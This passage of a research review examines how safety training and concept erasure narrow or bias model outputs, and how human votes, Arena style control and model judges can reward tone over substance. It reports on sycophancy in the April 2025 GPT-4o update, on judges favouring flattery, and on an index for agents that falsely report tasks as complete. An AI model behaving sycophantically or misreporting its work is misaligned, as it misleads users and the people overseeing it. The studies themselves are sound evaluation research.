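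Harmful requests have no useful baseline for diversity, but a model can refuse them safely without repeating one stock sentence. A refusal to help poison a neighbour can mention the neighbour, and a refusal to help forge a will can suggest a solicitor. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on replies that addressed what was harmful about each request. With one set of harmful requests, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters then gave harmful answers to 10.5% of test prompts, compared with 15.7% to 35.9% for six alternative sets of training replies. Much of the protection disappeared after further fine-tuning, which raised the rate to 70% for the tailored replies and 73% to 87% for the alternatives. The tailored replies also differed from the stock ones in length and detail, so variety alone may not explain the gain, but it did not make the model less safe.

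The same researchers found a likely reason for the uniformity. When they trained a model to give one fixed refusal, it reproduced the sentence almost perfectly after about 100 updates, even for harmful prompts it had not seen. It learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as quickly. Giving the same output for every harmful request is apparently easy to learn, whereas the tailored replies required the model to use the content of the request.

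The two chat models still varied their openings when given harmless instructions. But the researchers did not compare them with copies that had no safety training, and a story's first five words are weak evidence of how it ends.

### Where post-training narrows a model

Other experiments compare a model before and after post-training without separating the different aims of post-training. The most detailed, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), uses Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released copies from each stage of training. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training, then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The RL-Zero family went straight from the base model, a plain text predictor, to reinforcement learning.

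The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, programming and contested political questions. They turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averaged the distances between pairs of answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
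|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models were trained with the same methods in the same order but lost diversity at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Think was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models, while the examples for Instruct came from more sources. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct was fine-tuned from the Think model, which had already lost diversity, and this fine-tuning restored some of it.

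On creative-writing prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only the wording would have made the stories look more diverse, although they had become more alike in meaning. A judge model still preferred them to the base model's stories in more than 97% of comparisons.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping because it came from wrong answers. A base model that gives six different wrong answers to a sum is more diverse than one that always gives the right answer. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity both among all answers and among only the correct ones. This resembles the split between unavoidable and excess shift, with errors as the concept to remove. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained among the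 correct answers, so the model had narrowed far more than eliminating errors required. On a programming test, only 38% remained.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that diversity fell at two stages of training in a chain of three models built on Mistral-7B. The test used 200 questions with ten answers each and grouped the answers by overlap in content, measured by the Jaccard index, which is a cruder test than comparing their meanings. Average entropy was 2.17 in the base model, 2.02 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.90 after preference training. The maximum for ten answers is log 10, or 2.30. These averages correspond to roughly 8.8, 7.6 and 6.7 equally common kinds of answer. The share of questions whose ten answers all fell into one group rose from zero to 1.5% and then 4%.

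Springer and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in two families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". The variety of the stories increased with model size among the base models but decreased with size among the instruction-tuned ones. Asking a model for several different stories in a single response reduced the gap between the two groups but did not eliminate it.

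Springer and colleagues think the tuned models are copying the narrowness of their training examples. Models were less diverse when they fitted the examples more closely or trained on more of them. A larger model can fit the examples better, which would explain why larger models lose more diversity. To test the idea, the researchers trained models to write a short note about a text's subject before the text itself, then kept post-training from changing those notes. On the story task, this closed about 85% of the gap in diversity between a tuned model with 2.5 billion parameters and its base model.

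### Too varied as well as too uniform

Fine-tuning can also leave a model too varied, depending on what we compare it with. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. They call this the collision probability:

C = Σ pᵢ²

They divide the model's collision probability by that of a target, such as a population of human respondents. A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than the target, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more. We can also use the ideal model without violence as the target. For the sailor's return, the ideal model's collision probability is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375 and the steered model's is 0.82, so the ratio is 2.2.

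A model can also err by producing too much variety. Suppose nine in ten programmers solve a problem with a loop and the tenth uses recursion, while a model uses each half the time. The programmers' collision probability is 0.82 and the model's is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.61. The model is more varied than the programmers because it hasn't learned how strongly they prefer loops.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four gave answers that were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. They also fine-tuned on human solutions to programming problems, counting similar programs as partial collisions. The starting ratios there ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. With enough training data, the median ratios moved close to 1 on the surveys and towards 1, from above and below, on the programming problems.

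A theorem supports the result. If p is the target and r the model, then

|C(p) − C(r)| ≤ √KL(p‖r)

The right-hand side uses the same kind of divergence as before, but with the target as the first argument. If that divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. So a model that has learned its target well enough can't be much more or less varied than the target.

This is compatible with the losses in Olmo 3, because Karouzos and colleagues compared each model with its base model, while Skobelev and colleagues compared each with the source of its training data. A model that learns accurately from two teachers will be about as narrow as they are. A developer who wants to suppress violence by fine-tuning should therefore consider where the peaceful examples come from. A large sample of the original model's own non-violent stories is as diverse as the ideal baseline,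 and training on it should bring the model close to that diversity. A small collection of wholesome stories by two authors would teach the model to write like them.

### How much is due to safety

A large part of the lost diversity has little to do with suppressing harmful content. In the Instruct version of Olmo 3, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics problems, apparently because the reward favoured the most reliable way of solving them. The preference training in *The Alignment Tax* also reduced diversity, although it used UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons aimed mainly at helpful and truthful answers.

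*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues that optimising for safety can reduce creative variety and the representation of different groups, because safety calls for consistent behaviour while the other two goals call for variation. It draws on earlier studies, many of which concern alignment as a whole, and reports no new experiments. Rios-Sialer writes that making AI safe without making it homogeneous "remains understudied".

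To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same instructions and preferences, adding examples of avoiding harm to one and an equal number of ordinary examples to the other. Any difference in the variety of their answers to harmless prompts would come from the safety examples. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, so the share of diversity loss due to safety training is unknown.

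Steering changes one thing at a time, but most of the evidence on how it affects diversity comes from steering towards a concept rather than suppressing one. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two OLMo-2 models towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithful summaries to produce examples for training safety classifiers. They measured the diversity of each set of responses partly by how far a compression program could shrink it, because repetitive text compresses well. Stronger steering generally reduced diversity. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), however, steering to improve text in languages with little training data generally increased diversity, especially in smaller models.

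*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared suppression with amplification. Turning a feature down in a Qwen model reduced the ratio of distinct words to total words to 94% of its normal value, while turning it up by the same amount reduced the ratio to 46%. Suppression also preserved word variety in a Gemma model. These results are encouraging, but texts with varied wording can still describe the same scene.

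### Dialects and groups in detoxified text

Two older studies suppressed a harmful concept and examined whom the suppression affected. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Detoxification raised perplexity more on text in African-American English, and on text with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", than on text in white-aligned English, and the gap widened with stronger detoxification. Human raters saw similar trends in the models' writing, and quality fell when the model had to continue text in African-American English.

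This happened because the dialect and the identity words were correlated with toxicity in the data. Detoxification methods often treated both as signs of toxicity and steered the models away from them. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) distinguishes between covering topics about a group and covering the language its members use. A model could lose one without the other, for instance by writing about Black Americans only in standard English.

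These errors can also distort the baseline, as an overcautious violence classifier does. If a toxicity classifier removes harmless messages in African-American English from the baseline, the dialect's disappearance will look like an unavoidable result of removing toxicity.

### Towards men and white people

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) is the broadest test of who appears in images after erasure. The benchmark covers 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 logos, and 7 kinds of harmful or inappropriate content, such as violence and sexual content. It scores erasure methods on 13 metrics, two of which concern gender and ethnicity. The researchers applied five methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, both from 2022.

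To measure gender bias, they took 15 scenes and wrote each prompt in three forms. One read "A person walking down a street while holding an umbrella", and the others replaced "person" with "man" or "woman". They generated ten pictures per prompt and calculated

B = average of [similarity(neutral, man) − similarity(neutral, woman)]

If the neutral picture has a similarity of 0.850 to the picture of a man and 0.845 to the picture of a woman, the difference is 0.005. A positive average means the pictures of "a person" tend to look more like a man than a woman. For ethnicity, the researchers used ten scenes and compared the neutral pictures with pictures of white, Black and Asian people, with white as the reference group.

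The table shows two measures of similarity after the removal of harmful content, averaged over seven kinds of such content. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, compares what pictures contain, while SSIM compares their visual structure. Four of the methods used version 1.4, and FMN used version 2.1. ESD is the sign-reversing method from Gandikota and colleagues.

| Model | Men over women, CLIP | Men over women, SSIM | White over Black, CLIP | White over Asian, CLIP |
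|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4, unedited | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| CA | 0.011 | 0.062 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| ESD | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| UCE | 0.006 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| MACE | 0.008 | 0.054 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Version 2.1, unedited | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| FMN | −0.002 | −0.005 | 0.034 | 0.037 |

All four methods on version 1.4 moved the neutral pictures very slightly towards men by the CLIP measure, but two of the four moved them the other way by SSIM. In all five domains, ESD shifted the pictures towards men by the CLIP measure, and CA shifted them towards white people. Wei and colleagues write that ESD also increased ethnic bias, but in their figures it is unchanged or lower in every domain.

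Small averages can hide visible changes. In one example, the researchers prompted a model from which ESD had erased "clock" to show two people riding an elephant. The scores differed by less than 0.1, but the riders clearly looked more like the men than the women. A similarity score also reflects clothes, pose and scenery, so a developer can't use it to work out what share of the pictures show women. Counting the people in the pictures would measure that share more directly.

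Part of the improvement with FMN may not be real. After FMN removed harmful content, the share of prompts for unrelated objects that produced the requested object fell from 94.6% to 77.2%. If the edited model also responds less to the words "man" and "woman", its pictures for the two prompts will become more alike, and B will approach zero even if the prompt "a person" still produces mostly men.

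### When the removed pictures mostly show women

Removing nudity can also change the demographics of the people a model draws. Suppose that a model draws a woman half the time when asked for "a person", that 2% of these pictures contain nudity, and that 90% of the nude pictures show women. Ideal removal would discard 1.8 pictures of women and 0.2 of men out of every hundred, leaving women in 49.2% of the rest. If the edited model shows women only 35% of the time, ideal removal explains just 0.8 percentage points of the 15-point drop, and the rest is an off-target effect.

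The excess could arise in the same way as the unwanted cheerfulness in the publisher's stories. If most of the nude pictures used for training show women, the difference between nude and ordinary pictures will include femininity as well as nudity. An erasure method that pushes the model away from that difference will also make it less likely to draw clothed women.

*Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning* found that some methods for removing sexual and other unsafe content increased existing demographic biases by up to six times, and traced the increase to bias in the synthetic pictures used for the erasure training. The ratio alone doesn't indicate how noticeable the change would be, because a sixfold increase from a very small bias could still be small. To balance safety against fairness, the researchers changed the mix of training pictures. They searched for the best mix with Bayesian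 optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one.

Unbalanced pictures of nudity can't fully explain the results in *EMMA*, though. With ESD, the CLIP shift towards men was smallest for harmful content, where the score reached 0.007, and largest for everyday objects, where it reached 0.014. Nothing about erasing clocks should make a model draw fewer women. Wei and colleagues suggest that longer training causes larger shifts, since ESD and CA made the most updates to the model. This is a guess, because they tested only five methods, which differ in many other ways.

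### Green bananas and brown dogs

Erasure can also make pictures more uniform by weakening the model's ability to follow a prompt. If every request for two animals yields one animal in the middle of the frame, the pictures lose variety that the user asked for. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had been edited with other researchers' methods to remove nudity, using prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog".

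The prompts in the main test, T2I-CompBench++, did not mention nudity, so almost any drop in scores is an off-target effect. On average, scores fell by 41% for positioning objects correctly relative to each other, 29% for giving each object the right colour and 23% for drawing the right number of objects. Scores for shape fell less, by 10%.

The table compares seven of the edited models with the original. The researchers used 200 prompts likely to produce nudity, and the second column gives the share for which each method prevented it. The fourth column shows how well pictures matched the same prompts after the researchers removed the nudity from the wording, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man". The last column is the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better.

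| Method | Nudity prevented | Change in average composition score | Change on cleaned prompts | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | – | – | 17.9 |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | −2.9% | 18.0 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% | 18.2 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% | 18.3 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −9.2% | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −36.6% | 18.8 |
| ADV | 100% | −36.6% | −64.5% | 18.5 |
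| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% | 73.1 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between removing nudity and preserving composition. The most aggressive methods did the most damage, but UCE and ACE removed nearly all the nudity without lowering the average composition score. UCE's score for positions fell by 22% and ACE's by 31%, but better scores for shape and texture offset these losses in the average.

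The worst models' images also became repetitive. Two of these models kept producing the same backgrounds, such as brick walls, and EraseDiff tended to put a generic figure in the centre whatever the prompt specified. The Fréchet distance reflected EraseDiff's collapse but barely changed for ADV, even though ADV had lost more than a third of its composition score and often left out the first object in a prompt.

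These composition results, like those in *EMMA*, come from models released in 2022 and may not carry over to newer designs. Erasure research has since moved to models that produce a picture in a few steps instead of dozens. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that poorly designed erasure could amplify demographic bias in pictures and suppress legitimate artistic or educational work. Repeating the umbrella and banana prompts on a few-step model, before and after erasure, would show whether the same side effects occur.

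## What human preference tests pick up

A developer can count endings in stories or women in pictures only after deciding to look for them. A preference test doesn't require that decision, because people or a model just compare two outputs and choose the better one. Suppose the publisher gives the same prompts to its original and steered models and shows readers the stories in unlabelled pairs, and readers choose the steered model's story 58% of the time. They may just have liked the happy endings that came with the steering, so the result doesn't show that suppressing violence made the model safer or more useful.

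### From suppression to a win

If suppression makes outputs more positive and raters favour positive outputs, a suppressed model can win a preference test without being any safer or more useful, so the win alone is not evidence that it is either.

The first premise has only indirect support. Braun and colleagues found that adding toxicity made one model's summaries more negative, but they did not report whether removing it made them more positive.

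The second premise has more support, although the effect may be small. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that preferred answers were more positive on average than rejected ones in PRISM and UltraFeedback, two collections of comparisons that developers use for training. The gap was larger in PRISM. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), however, found that sentiment barely helped to separate chosen answers from rejected ones. These findings are compatible because a slight average difference in a large collection can be statistically significant and still be almost useless for predicting which of two answers a person will choose.

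Developers also train reward models to predict human preferences, and these models tend to favour positive words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used reward models to score single-token answers to a prompt asking for the "greatest thing ever". Positive words scored higher, but the prompt calls for a positive answer, so this is weak evidence about other prompts.

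No published study appears to have suppressed a harmful concept, measured the change in positivity, and asked people to choose between the outputs of the original and altered models. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) came closest in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, which they describe as the first human evaluation of activation steering. They added six emotions, including joy, fear and disgust, to the output of an uncensored variant of Llama 3 8B, and collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people. At a moderate strength of about 0.15, people noticed most of the emotions and still found the text comprehensible. Disgust and fear had the strongest effects, and surprise had hardly any. Diallo and colleagues did not ask people which version they preferred, and they added emotions instead of suppressing a harmful concept.

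There is better evidence that votes don't always reflect safety. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, then received their users' votes and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten chatbots gained ground on a reference chatbot from NVIDIA, after an adjustment for answer length and formatting. But one chatbot's score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much help a model gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The votes may not have caused that change, but the agents' instructions did not mention safety, and votes on ordinary questions contain little information about it. For example, we can't tell from a user's choice between two lemon cake recipes which model would refuse a harmful request.

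### A mediator, not a confounder

Researchers often call style or tone a "confounder" in comparisons like the publisher's. A confounder is a common cause of the two things whose relationship is being measured. If the publisher had sent its easy prompts to the steered model and its hard ones to the original, difficulty would have affected both which model wrote a story and how much readers liked it. Sending every prompt to both models prevents this.

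Positivity is a mediator, a step between the intervention and the preference, because steering makes the stories more positive and their positivity then affects readers' choices. Most features that researchers adjust for are also mediators. *MedArena* (2026), which compares models by clinicians' preferences, reports a "confounder analysis" of length, headings, lists, bold text and citations, all of which the models produced. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) uses the more accurate term when it analyses how stylistic features, such as the density of clichés, mediate readers' preferences.

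Unlike a confounder, a mediator doesn't make the 58% misleading as a measure of which model readers prefer. Readers did prefer the steered model's stories, and similar readers given similar prompts should do so again. But the publisher would be wrong to assume it knows why they preferred them.

We can describe how much of the preference might be due to tone by converting the win rate p into log-odds:

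L = log [p / (1 − p)]

A 50% win rate has log-odds of zero, and a 58% win rate has log-odds of log(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. If positivity alone contributes 0.25 of that, the remaining 0.07 corresponds to a win rate of 1/(1 + e^−0.07), or about 52%. Most of the steered model's advantage would come from its positive tone.

Part of that tone is unavoidable. The steered stories scored 0.44 higher on sentiment than the original model's stories. Losing the violent stories accounts for 0.14 of that, and the remaining 0.30 is excess. If each point of sentiment adds 0.57 to the log-odds, the unavoidable shift contributes 0.08 and the excess shift 0.17. A method that removed the violence without adding the excess cheerfulness would leave log-odds of 0.15, or a win rate of about 54%.

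Adding and subtracting contributions this way is an approximation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered a model, split the effect on its decisions into direct and mediated parts, and notes that the parts don't sum exactly to the total on a log-odds scale. The discrepancy can be large if tone matters much more in some pairs than in others. Suppose tone adds 2.5 to the log-odds in half the pairs and subtracts 2 in the other half, perhaps because readers of funeral stories dislike cheerfulness. The average contribution is still 0.25, but with the same 0.07 from everything else, the steered model would win about 93% of the first half and 13% of the second, or 53% overall instead of 58%.

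### What an adjustment for tone assumes

In practice, a researcher would have to estimate positivity's contribution (0.25 here), usually by regressing readers' choices on the difference in sentiment within each pair. The estimate requires assumptions that comparing the two models did not.

Giving both models the same prompts makes the comparison between them fair, but nobody assigned the tone of each story, so a confounder may have influenced both the tone and the vote. Suppose readers care only whether a story has a proper ending, and proper endings also tend to make stories more positive. A regression that includes sentiment but not the quality of the ending will attribute to sentiment an effect it doesn't have. If the steered model also writes better endings, adjusting for sentiment will then subtract a real improvement.

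Adding a measure of the endings to the regression helps only if steering did not change them. If steering improved the endings, and better endings made the stories more cheerful, adjusting for endings removes part of steering's effect, but leaving them out distorts the estimate for tone. Ordinary regression can't solve both problems without further assumptions about how the steering worked.

The simple calculation may also be wrong because it assumes that readers value positivity equally in both models' stories. A joke may improve a story about a village fair but spoil one about a shipwreck, so how much jokes help each model depends on which subjects it still writes about.

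Comparing only equally positive stories still relies on these assumptions. Since the steered model is usually more cheerful, this matches its gloomier stories with the original model's happier ones. The steered stories may be gloomier because the prompt was sad or because they broke off before a happy ending, neither of which is typical of the model.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The largest attempts to separate style from substance come from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website for comparing models. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer. The site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each model a strength β. The log-odds that model A beats model B are β_A − β_B.

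In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The features were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the researchers divided the difference by the sum, so a 20-token gap counts for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) and for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33). The approach builds on *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which adjusted a judge model's preferences for length. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the aim as estimating what the preference would be if every model had the same style.

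Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Li and colleagues call the style features confounders but add that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. They also warn that length may correlate with quality, for instance when a longer answer to a reasoning question works through the steps.

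Huang and colleagues report a real counterpart to the publisher's calculation. In their first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Before adjusting for style, NVIDIA's chatbot scored 1,182 and the best agent-trained chatbot scored 1,161, a lead that means an expected win rate of about 53% on their scale. After adjusting for length and formatting, the scores were 1,095 and 1,094.

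A lead that disappears after adjustment may still have been deserved. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested whether such adjustments bring a ranking closer to capability, using votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Chatbot Arena. Their fullest adjustment, for formatting, length and language, moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks. On the live site in July 2026, style control raised GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and lowered Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

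The adjusted rankings did not agree better with independent tests than the raw ranking did. For the 38 models that are also in a broad capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, the rank correlation with that index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after the full adjustment. On all seven capability tests that Zilinskas and colleagues used, the raw ranking agreed slightly better than the one adjusted for formatting, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The adjustment may remove a bias towards attractive layout, or it may penalise good models for organising their answers well. The researchers couldn't tell which from votes alone, so they recommend publishing both rankings.

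A suppressed model and its original are near-copies, unlike most pairs compared on sites such as Arena. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores predict. They attribute this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. If two versions of a story differ mainly in their endings, for example, the ending may well decide the vote. If the 1.37 factor applies to the log-odds, a 58% win rate over the original would correspond to a difference in general strength that predicts a win rate of only about 56%.

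### Sentiment control

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to tone. They had a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, label the chatbot's side of each conversation as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. The judge had to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, so a calm account of a war should count as neutral. They added these labels and emoji counts to the regression, then repeated the analysis without the length and formatting variables.

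| Feature | Coefficient with length and formatting | Coefficient without them |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headings | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

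Voters favoured positive answers, but the coefficient for length is more than eight times the one for a very positive tone. Leaving out length and formatting raises the tone coefficient by about half, so some of the apparent preference for cheerful answers is a preference for long or well-formatted ones. Emojis made almost no difference.

Also adjusting for tone and emojis changed the rankings noticeably. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for an expressive style, dropped, while Claude 3.7, whose style was more subdued, rose.

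Chen and colleagues also calculated how often answers with one tone beat answers with another. Each cell in the next table gives the win rate of the row's tone against the column's tone.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
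| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.56. This is a raw win rate, not adjusted for answer length or model quality. If the more enthusiastic models were also newer and better, some of their advantage came from quality rather than tone. Even if tone accounted for all of it, steering would have to make about half of the publisher's neutral stories very positive to add roughly 0.25 to the log-odds.

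Surprisingly, very negative answers beat both negative and neutral ones. Chen and colleagues think this is because of prompts such as "Roast me", where users ask for insults. This gives the publisher a reason not to assume that readers always prefer a brighter story, since someone who orders a ghost story may prefer the frightening version.

The sample answers in LMArena's older copy of the post suggest another explanation. The example of a very negative tone is blunt but correct in saying that nobody has ever carried Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. The example of a negative tone scolds a user for the wording of a puzzle about a girl's sisters, then gives seven when the answer is one. A voter who rejected the second answer may have minded the mistake more than the scolding. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they illustrate Chen and colleagues' caveat that their data are observational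 and that positive answers may also tend to be better.

### What the Arena does now

According to Huang and colleagues, the Arena has shown its ranking with style control by default since May 2025. According to the April 2025 post, sentiment control would also be added to every category soon. That seems not to have happened, since Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers July 2025 to October 2026, has no entry on it. However, the site could have introduced the option between the post and the start of the log.

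The site doesn't apply style control everywhere. In August 2025 it made the unadjusted ranking the default for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it added two other corrections for battles that begin partway through an ordinary chat. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Unlike an adjustment for tone, these corrections don't risk removing something that the model did well, because neither advantage comes from the new answer.

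The Arena has also begun to use measures other than votes. In October 2026 it launched an Alignment Index to detect agents that take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or deceptively report a task as complete. However, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has also offered automatic rankings since July 2026, using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. If those users favour a cheerful tone, the reward models may learn to score it higher.

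### When a model does the judging

Automatic judges can also have preferences that people don't share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models and three judge models for reliance on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They changed each feature directly, which avoids some of the problems of regression. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, for example by calling the user's question about exercise insightful. Rewriting can change other things by accident, so they had the model rewrite the result again without the feature. They compared the two rewritten versions, a counterfactual pair that should differ mainly in that feature.

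For each feature, 100 pairs each received three human judgements, and the majority was taken as the human preference. Overall, the preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The models chose the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the comparisons.

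Flattery produced one of the largest gaps between model judges and people. The three judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A publisher that replaced its readers with such a judge could therefore pick a flattering model even though readers had no preference. These judges are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

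The reward models chose flattery about as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the pairs. Matching average rates can hide this disagreement. If people and a model each choose the flattering answer half the time but for unrelated reasons, they will disagree on half the pairs.

The training data is part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, people chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one answer had it. The models exaggerated such tendencies. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was 0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, who on average slightly disliked the exaggerated versions.

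Bharadwaj and colleagues then gave the reward models extra training examples in which the exaggerated answer was the worse one. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, but disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had already preferred flattering answers slightly less often than people did, so the extra training overcorrected.

In the human preference study, people did not favour flattery overall when it was the main difference between two answers. The study used single exchanges in English, artificial rewrites and only three judgements per pair, and it did not test cheerfulness separately from flattery. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a correlation between a feature and ordinary votes as proof that people want more of that feature.

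### An update that passed its user tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Suppression did not cause this change, but the case shows how a change in manner can go undetected in the tests that a developer would also use on a suppressed model.

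OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that included, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

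Before release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not been asked to check for sycophancy, and none of the tests that decide a release measured it. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the good results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

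OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account, it also committed to treating personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good.

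The updated model praised people, and OpenAI says it also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A sentiment score might have missed those effects or counted some of them as a more negative tone. The user tests measured whether people liked the model, and apparently they did.

### Whether a pleasant tone should count

Adjusting for cheerfulness can remove part of what makes the stories good for readers who enjoy it. A nervous baker, for example, may get more from a recipe that includes some encouragement. On this view, the publisher's 58% is the right number for deciding which stories readers would rather have, because the adjusted 52% describes a comparison that no reader will make.

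*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), which distinguishes engaging with a person's view from deferring to it, gives some support to this reply. People preferred answers rewritten to be more receptive, including people who did not sympathise with the person asking. The preference was about four times as strong for rewritten human comments as for rewritten model answers, which may have been fairly receptive before rewriting. If raters who think the asker is wrong still prefer the receptive answer, they can't be doing so merely because they like being told they are right.

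But people can also like answers that are bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In the first, people read about a dispute in which others had judged the main character to be wrong. In the second, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. People rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more certain that they were right, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 28% lower in the first experiment and 10% lower in the second.

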